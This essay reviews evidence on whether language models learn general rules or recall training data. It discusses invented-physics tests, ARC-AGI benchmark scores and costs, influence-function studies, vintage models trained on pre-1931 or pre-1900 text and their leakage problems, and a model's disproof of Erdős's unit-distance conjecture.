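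All these models are now two or three years old. Zhang (2026) notes in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* that by 2026 frontier models were scoring close to the maximum on the school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A current model can also do arithmetic in an unfamiliar base by writing out every carry or converting the numbers with a line of code. Newer tests therefore change much more of a problem than its number base or the names in it.

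### Physics in invented worlds

Zhang described worlds with different laws of physics and asked models to work out the laws. In the easiest world, force determines a body's speed instead of its acceleration (F = mv rather than F = ma), so a block moves at full speed the instant somebody starts to pull it. Zhang gave the models 12 such observations in everyday language, without stating the law, and banned words such as "inertia" and "Newton" from their answers.

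Each trial had four steps, and the model started a new session for each one:

1. It proposed rules that explained the observations.
2. It rewrote them so that somebody else could apply them.
3. It used them to predict new cases, with numbers.
4. It looked for mistakes in its own work.

To pass, a model had to get the first three steps entirely right. In two of the three worlds, its rules also had to form a compact and well-organised set. Zhang ran five trials each with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose sizes are secret. (Li's test of obscure facts put GPT-5.5 at very roughly 4.7 trillion parameters.)

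In the F = mv world, 6 of the 15 trials passed. Another three, all by GPT-5.5, had the physics right but failed because the rules were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini did worst, and in four of its five trials it interpreted the observations as following F = ma, which they contradicted.

The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which a cart stops when nobody pushes it and heavy things fall faster. Models have read a great deal about this theory, nearly always as an example of a mistake. Again, 6 of 15 trials passed. In the third, every measurable quantity loses 1 per cent of its value each second, and no trial passed, even though Zhang did not require well-organised rules there. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often calculated the wrong amount because they used ordinary physics instead, which is the same kind of mistake as answering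 72 in base 9.

The models were poor at noticing such mistakes. In each world, the final review reported no mistakes in at least two thirds of the trials that contained one.

Each model had only five trials, and versions of Claude and GPT did the marking, with a human check only if they disagreed often. People would also find some of these worlds easier than others. Many beginners in physics believe that steady motion needs a steady push, so the F = mv world might be easier for them than for a physicist, or for a model that has learned a physicist's habits from textbooks.

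### Famous discoveries in disguise

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on real episodes from the history of science, with their names hidden. The model had to pick which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, meaning one that makes the same predictions as the other with less structure. Einstein's relativity, for example, does without the aether that Hendrik Lorentz had assumed.

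With the real names, the model chose correctly in 87 per cent of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name with an arbitrary label, it scored 48 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When they also withheld the statistics on how well each account fitted the data, it scored 53 per cent.

| Episode | Trials | Named | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 12 | 67% | 42% | 50% |
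| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 12 | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two cases constructed for the test | 24 | 83% | 25% | 38% |

The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as though it is recalling the answer rather than judging. Relativity seems to fit this explanation, because its characteristic formula, (1 − v²)^(−1/2), is recognisable whatever the letters stand for.

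The last row fits it less well. The researchers constructed these cases, so the model can hardly have read about them, yet its accuracy fell from 83 per cent to 25 per cent after the disguise. Meaningful names probably help a reader to follow an argument as well as to remember it, and the disguise removes both kinds of help. A physicist might also struggle to compare two theories whose quantities had labels like "x7". The 60 trials are five questions repeated 12 times each, so the result could easily change with different episodes. Results from one 20-billion-parameter model are also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

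### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They trained a small transformer (109 million parameters), the type of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict each planet's next position almost perfectly.

They then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet. This should be easy for a model that had already learned Newton's law of gravitation, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance. The forces it predicted were wrong. The simplest formulas that fitted these predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas.

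MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) explains the result through the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would appear, but Newton's law also applied to tides and cannonballs. In Vafa's simpler tests, models learned the position of an imaginary frog on a short row of lily pads from its calls of "left", "right" and "stay", but did worse as the number of lily pads grew. In the board game Othello, they predicted legal moves well but were bad at inferring where all the pieces were.

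An orbit model can predict orbits using Kepler's ellipses alone, so nothing in its training rewarded it for finding the force. The carrying shortcut in addition is similar, because it gives nearly all the benefit of the full rule. A language model is trained on a much wider range of evidence about gravity, including textbooks that state the law. Vafa's result shows that a model can predict well without learning the underlying law, but it is not evidence that larger models with broader training can never learn one.

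### What an ARC puzzle demands

Altered problems still resemble something in the corpus. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a test in which each puzzle has its own rule. This first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. A nonprofit foundation, ARC Prize, runs the tests and an annual competition.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow and leave open ones unchanged, regardless of their colour or size. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, follows the same format with rules that are harder to find.

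Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with simple games. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions to work out what is an obstacle and what is a switch, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it.

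The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game. A model gets 100 per cent only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

### How people do

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100 per cent of its tasks, which is true of people as a group. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave ARC-AGI-1 to more than 1,700 people, who on average solved 76 per cent of the training puzzles and 64 per cent of the harder public evaluation puzzles. Nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of its testers had solved within two attempts, and the average tester solved about 60 per cent.

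The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The median excludes players who gave up, so an average person would score below 100 per cent.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

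GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024. At the end of that year, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. ARC Prize later estimated that the lower-scoring run cost about 200 dollars a puzzle.

Systems took a little longer to do well on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use the largest commercial models.

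The commercial models also improved quickly, especially on ARC-AGI-3. The best verified score was 0.51 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored nearly 100 per cent. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, its analysis of GPT-6 Astra and Faisal's report. None of the developers publishes the size of these models.

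| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
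| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two columns differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, which treats all companies' models alike, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapter, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses it when it gets long. This is closer to how a person plays, since people don't have to write down everything they want to remember after each move.

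With the adapter and the most reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that models tended either to fail at a game or, if they worked out its mechanics, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they won.

The model used notes to keep track of a game. In one game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote down the length of each and planned in its own shorthand, with commands to extend one to 3 and retract another to 2. When it could also run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools.

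ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not regard it as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many situations in life.

### The cost of solving a puzzle

ARC Prize reports the cost of each score, and high scores can be expensive. At the end of 2025, the winning competition entry scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a puzzle (ARC Prize). According to a copy of the same analysis on the Longterm Wiki, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. A system Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle.

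The GPT-6 Astra run that scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before small bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. In the standard set-up, the run with the most reasoning cost $26,000, compared with almost $50,000 for the run with none, presumably because the model wastes fewer moves when it reasons before acting.

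### Whether practice on similar puzzles explains the gains

A developer can train a model on thousands of ARC-style puzzles, including artificial ones. The model may then do well on hidden puzzles because it has practised that kind of puzzle, not because it has become better at learning new things in general.

There is some evidence of such practice. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. According to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, models have matched the digits to the right colours even though the prompt didn't mention colours. They almost certainly learned this convention from ARC data in their training.

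Models can also do fairly well with practice on puzzles alone. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It was trained on no human writing, but it solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to those puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

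Scores have also fallen when the format changed. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on the first and 2.55 per cent on the second. Fully general skill at the older puzzles should have carried over better.

The best reply is that the low scores came largely from the way the models had to play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense its record of the game. Zeng and colleagues used a system called Schema, which has a model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what has happened, and plan with it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent. The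 model's parameters did not change, so practice during training cannot explain the improvement.

This result also has weaknesses. ARC Prize has not verified it, the games were public, and Schema reran the low-scoring ones with more reasoning and kept the better score. People also supplied the method of writing and testing a program, which the player is supposed to work out as part of the test.

Practice probably accounts for some of the gains on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but memorised answers cannot account for the high scores on unpublished puzzles, because each has a different rule. The scores are good evidence that models generalise to new puzzles of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence about problems that differ in kind from anything in training. People have practice too, since most players of ARC-AGI-3 have presumably played other games.

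The first scores on a new format are the most informative, because no developer can have trained for it. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Two other approaches are to test models whose training text predates the answer, and to look at research problems that nobody had solved before.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also approach the question from the other end, by looking for the training documents that made an answer more likely. Deleting text and retraining the model, as Liu and colleagues did, would be far too expensive to repeat for each of millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

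influence of document z on answer a = −∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the document, and p(a) is the probability it gives to the answer. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that would raise a quantity fastest, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current parameters. The formula estimates whether a little more training on the document would make the answer more probable.

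Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

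Factual answers depended heavily on a few documents, which differed from question to question. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Mathematical answers depended more evenly on many documents, and a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that had different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code.

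A student who learns to calculate slopes from worked examples and then solves new problems does much the same thing. But the questions were easy, and five million documents are a small sample of a pretraining corpus. The method is also open to doubt. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests, partly because the calculation needs rough approximations for models this large.

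Studies that count text avoid these approximations. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) counted how often phrases from a question and its answer occur together in the training data of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. These counts were closely related to performance on factual questions, but much less closely to performance on translation and reasoning. This agrees with Ruis's result, which came from an entirely different method.

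A model can apply a general procedure more accurately to familiar material. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues showed in 2022 that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, did arithmetic much more accurately with numbers that were common in its training corpus. In some tests, the gap in accuracy between the most and least common numbers was more than 70 percentage points. If the model had fully learned the procedure, its accuracy would not depend on how common a number was in the corpus.

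In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches the trillions of tokens its OLMo models were trained on and finds, within seconds, long passages that match a model's answer word for word. Anyone can use it to check whether a striking phrase or a line of calculation appears in the training data. A match alone does not prove copying, and the search cannot find a source that the model has paraphrased.

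## Historical experiments: models trained only on text from before a given date

A model trained only on text from before a chosen date is called a vintage model, a term from the AI researcher Owain Evans. Such a model cannot have memorised a discovery made after that date. A search for leaked answers in a modern corpus may be incomplete, because paraphrases and near-copies are easy to miss. A date limit excludes them all, along with the textbooks and popular articles that take the discovery for granted.

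According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, though it would cost much less than training a model only on earlier text. Later knowledge is especially hard to remove when it bears on a question only through cause and effect. For example, a model asked which European alliances look dangerous in 1911 may avoid mentioning the First World War and still pick out the ones that led to it. Disguising the question doesn't always work either, since the model in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* recognised relativity from its algebra.

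### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of this kind. In a February 2026 conversation, transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought a system that could pass was still a few years away. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a colleague, he moved the cutoff to 1910 and again said that AI could not yet do it ("clearly no"). He considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, and said that AI systems did not yet have that kind of creativity. His answer was a judgement, since nobody had trained a large model on such a corpus.

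The exact cutoff year matters. Einstein had the central idea of general relativity in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall feels no weight, so gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region. In 1911 he used this idea to calculate that the sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about 1.7, because it also accounts for the curvature of space. A model trained on text that included German physics journals up to the end of 1911 would therefore start from Einstein's half-finished theory. Training only on English text would leave out most of the relevant physics, whatever the cutoff.

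These two numbers would also be useful for marking the test. A model that derives 1.7 arcseconds has either gone beyond the 1911 paper or been trained on later text, whereas vague remarks about gravity and geometry are easy to read too much into.

### A model from 1930

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest vintage model with published results (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is slightly less than GPT-3's corpus, and about 310 lifetimes of reading for our two-hour-a-day reader. The cutoff date comes from copyright law, since works from 1930 have now entered the public domain in the United States.

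The team also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation, so any difference between the two models should come from the text. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic but clearly worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved that gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

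Some vintage models also score lower because the tests use modern English. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, rewrote 2,048 questions about everyday situations in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Their model, TypewriterLM, improved from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while Alibaba's modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Talkie's score barely changed, so the modern English is probably not its main problem.

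To test how well talkie predicts events after its training text ends, Levine and colleagues measured how many bits per byte it needed to encode each of nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They then averaged the results by decade. The average rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This fits the idea that a model trained on text up to 1930 can partly predict the next few years, because that text often mentions the politicians and machines involved, but contains little that would help it predict the space race.

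The curve is hard to interpret on its own, because descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict. Luo and colleagues checked this with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Their vintage models also needed more bits for events after their cutoffs, while the modern Llama 3.1 needed about the same number for every period, or slightly fewer for recent ones. The rise therefore comes from the cutoff, but it reflects unfamiliar wording as well as unfamiliar events. For example, talkie would give a sentence about a television network a low probability even if it had predicted broadcasting.

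### Learning to program from examples

Talkie's corpus ends before the first digital computers, so it should contain no program in a modern language. Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn Python, a language from 1991, from a few examples in the prompt. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Each prompt contained some randomly chosen Python functions, followed by the start of a new function and a description of what it should do. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if any worked.

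The team ran this test on pairs of vintage and modern models of increasing size. The vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones, which had seen code in training, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All the vintage models' correct solutions were one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a cipher function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, so that "dog" becomes "itl", and the model had to write the function that reverses it. The model copied the code and changed "+ 5" to "− 5", which is correct. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands inverse functions, which is possible, since people wrote plenty about ciphers before 1931. But the line has only three plus or minus signs, so a model that copies it and sometimes changes a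 sign at random could well hit the right one within 100 attempts.

In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) writes that a smart human from the 1930s could learn Python without any trouble, and that talkie can't, "not really". This describes the result fairly, but the person Sloan imagines would have weeks to practise and a computer that reports errors, while talkie had a few examples and couldn't run its code.

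In a later experiment, *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm gave talkie much more practice by fine-tuning it on 100,000 records of software agents working on programming tasks, and did the same with its modern twin. Both then tried to fix 446 real faults in open-source software. Talkie fixed 4.48 per cent of them, or 20 on average, and the twin fixed 5.75 per cent, or about 26. The margins of error are 0.69 and 1.04 percentage points, so the difference may be chance. After enough practice, it seems to matter surprisingly little that talkie's earlier reading stopped in 1930. However, both scores are so low that the test might not detect an advantage on harder work. The experiment also did not test learning from a handful of examples, because fine-tuning changed the model's parameters.

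### Relativity and quanta from pre-1900 text

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis comes closest to attempting Hassabis's test, though with an earlier cutoff and a much smaller model. Hla first trained the model, GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of text meant to predate 1900. He then trained it further on physics texts of the period and fine-tuned it to answer physics questions.

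In the last stage, described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reinforcement learning trained the model to reason about why the nineteenth-century physics it knew could not explain certain observations. The prompts covered the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot bodies and radioactive decay. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, but for some metals faint violet light does this while bright red light does not. If light were simply a wave, brightness should matter more than colour. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets whose size depends on the colour. After 385 training steps, the model scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

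The prompts gave the model a lot of help. Physicists in 1900 faced many unexplained measurements, most of which turned out to have unremarkable explanations. Someone who knew which ones would overturn physics selected those for the model and presented them as contradictions. Training could also steer the model towards the solution even if the prompts did not contain it, because whoever designs the scoring knows modern physics. An improving score therefore shows that a small model can learn to discuss the failures of classical physics in a way a modern marker approves of, but it is not evidence that the model would have found quantum theory or relativity by itself.

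According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the base model "includes some post-1900 data", and Hla also trained a version without it. The later data seriously weakens a test about quanta. In December 1900, Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts, so even a few pages from the following years could reveal the answer.

Hla has also trained a model with a slightly later cutoff. *GPT-1905* describes it as having learned Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. Lorentz had published most of the equations needed for special relativity by 1904, so this model would only have to reinterpret them. Reinterpreting them was a great achievement in 1905, but a much smaller step than developing the theory from the physics of 1899.

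### Keeping later text out

Facts from after the cutoff date leak into almost every vintage corpus. When somebody asked talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but such filters miss some modern documents with wrong dates and some old books with new introductions or footnotes.

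Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, from which they removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. An earlier model trained on London English from 1800 to 1875 would write "Digitized by Google". TypewriterLM still learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both to journals and other series that the library catalogue dated by their first year, so all later volumes of a journal that began in 1890 could pass the date filter.

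Luo and colleagues also asked several vintage models about 1,744 events from before and after the models' cutoffs. The table shows the results for the chat versions of three of these models. An answer about an event before the cutoff counts only if it gives the right year and adds correct information. For later events, any correct information counts as a leak.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events leaked |
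|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 0.2% |

The low leakage rates are weak evidence that the corpora are clean, because a model that recalls hardly anything about events before its cutoff would also fail to recall most of what had leaked in from after it. The London model leaked nothing, but it also could not properly answer a single question about earlier events. As vintage models get larger and recall more, the same contamination in the corpus will affect their answers more.

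Dating the text is even harder when books carry no dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with 983 million parameters and an intended cutoff of 1840. For the first corpus, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Almost none of the corpus came from after 1644, but it included some twentieth-century material. When given the names of the Qing reigns up to 1850, the model trained on this corpus named the next one, which began after the intended cutoff.

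For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify most of the books, then deleted paragraphs containing names and dates from after the cutoff. He then searched the new corpus for signs of modern writing that the cleaning had not used, and still found at least four books from after the cutoff and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

He also compared the model's surprise at historical annals with that of a modern model. The ratio of the first to the second was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. The rise was gradual and began before 1840 because the court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820, so it is not clear evidence of a successful cutoff. In a separate experiment with smaller models, adding later court records reduced the rise from 33 to 16 per cent. The curve therefore shows which sources a model has trained on, and it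 did not reveal any of the contamination Liu already knew about. A vintage model with a convincing surprise curve may still have trained on a page that invalidates the test.

Ranke-4B is a family of models by economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, with cutoffs at several dates from 1913 to 1946. According to Luo and colleagues, the family was trained on 80 billion tokens. Comparing its models can help detect text from after a cutoff in the training data. If the 1913 model describes an invention of the 1930s as well as the 1946 model does, it either made a remarkable prediction or was trained on text from after 1913.

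### Bad scans and modern teachers

All of talkie's training text had to come from paper, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, is full of stray punctuation and broken words. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer scanning systems based on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into text that is supposed to contain none.

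Turning a vintage model into a chat assistant adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, whose regular structure makes them easy to convert. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's replies during training, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version wrote its replies as listicles.

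Luo and colleagues were stricter about their fine-tuning data, in which every answer could contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write some of the questions and select the examples. A careful test of discovery should probably use the base model, or at least check whether the base model assigns an unusually high probability to the fine-tuned model's idea.

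### What failure and success would prove

Talkie is weak by current standards. On the everyday-situations test it scores 49.8 per cent, against 48.8 for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. It is better at recognising what people of the past would have written than at answering questions about the past, where it can even be worse than modern models. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When *Chronologic* instead compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, talkie's base version beat the modern models in that comparison.

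If talkie fails to discover general relativity, the simplest explanation is that it can't do physics. The failure would support the claim that language models can't make conceptual leaps only if the same model could solve ordinary physics problems from the period its training text covers.

Failures would be more informative if the models were larger. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at about GPT-3's level in the summer of 2026, but copies of the project's page from September still describe the release as a plan. They estimate that their corpus could grow to well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. That would still be less than a tenth of what Llama 3 trained on, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less. Methods that get more out of each token, such as the ensembles of models trained on small corpora, might make up part of the difference.

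Success would be much stronger evidence, even from one model. It would show that processing the writing of 1911 can be enough to reach the new theory, without a laboratory or any memory of the answer. But the experimenters would have to rule out leakage, use prompts that didn't point to the solution, and limit the number of attempts. If a model produced a million theories and a physicist who knows general relativity picked out the right one, the physicist would have done an important part of the work.

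Very few people made these leaps either. In 1900 Lord Kelvin identified two of the problems that led to relativity and quantum theory, but solved neither. Einstein took eight years to get from imagining a falling person to the finished theory, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. David Hilbert arrived at nearly the same equations in November 1915, but only after hearing Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer. A model that fails Hassabis's test has done no worse than almost every physicist of the time. The test suits his purpose of finding out whether an AI system can match the full range of human ability, but it is far too hard for comparing a model with one ordinary person.

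Discoveries that several people made independently would be a fairer first test. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on photocopying. Alonzo Church reached Turing's main negative result by a different route in the same year, so it was evidently within reach of more than one person using the mathematics of the early 1930s. If a vintage model could find results like this but not general relativity, that would show much more clearly how far it can go beyond the text it was trained on.

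## Observed discoveries: what models have added to what they read

No vintage model has discovered anything important yet, but larger models trained on modern text have. As recently as early 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was asking why models that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had never made a new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

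Nobody had a convincing answer. According to the writer Noah Carl, Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was not sure of the reason but expected scaling to change it. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, the economist Tyler Cowen recalls joking in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

The essayist Gwern gives a fuller answer in *LLM Daydreaming*. A finished model's parameters are frozen, so it cannot learn from its own thoughts. It also does nothing between prompts, while a person may have an idea during a walk or a night's sleep. Gwern proposes a background loop in which a program picks two stored facts at random, one model looks for a connection and another judges whether it is interesting. The program then adds the good ideas to the store, where they can form new pairs. A store of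 only a million facts has about 500 billion pairs, and almost none of them yield a good idea. Gwern guesses that the search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

Models have since made discoveries, most clearly in mathematics. A model can solve an open problem by recalling a forgotten result, using ideas from a combination of fields that few people know, or having a new idea. Only a new idea would take it far beyond what it has read.

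### Solutions that were already published

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AIChief reports that he soon withdrew the claim. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of Erdős's problems, had pointed out that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in print. The search was useful because the problems were still listed as open, but the model had added nothing to what people had written.

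### Points one unit apart

Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model did solve one of Erdős's best-known problems. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing has almost 2n, because most points have four neighbours at that distance and each pair is shared by two points.

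A finer grid gives more pairs. If one unit is five grid steps long, most points have 12 partners one unit away, such as the point three steps across and four up. That makes almost 6n pairs. With well-chosen units, the number grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs.

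The proof starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this number system the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a step of length one. Erdős got more unit steps by using more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. The number of unit steps then grows exponentially, and projecting a bounded piece of each system onto the plane gives the required points.

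Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace the endless sequences to Golod and Shafarevich, and the counting argument that produces the unit steps to Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Other mathematicians had used similar sequences to construct codes and pack spheres.

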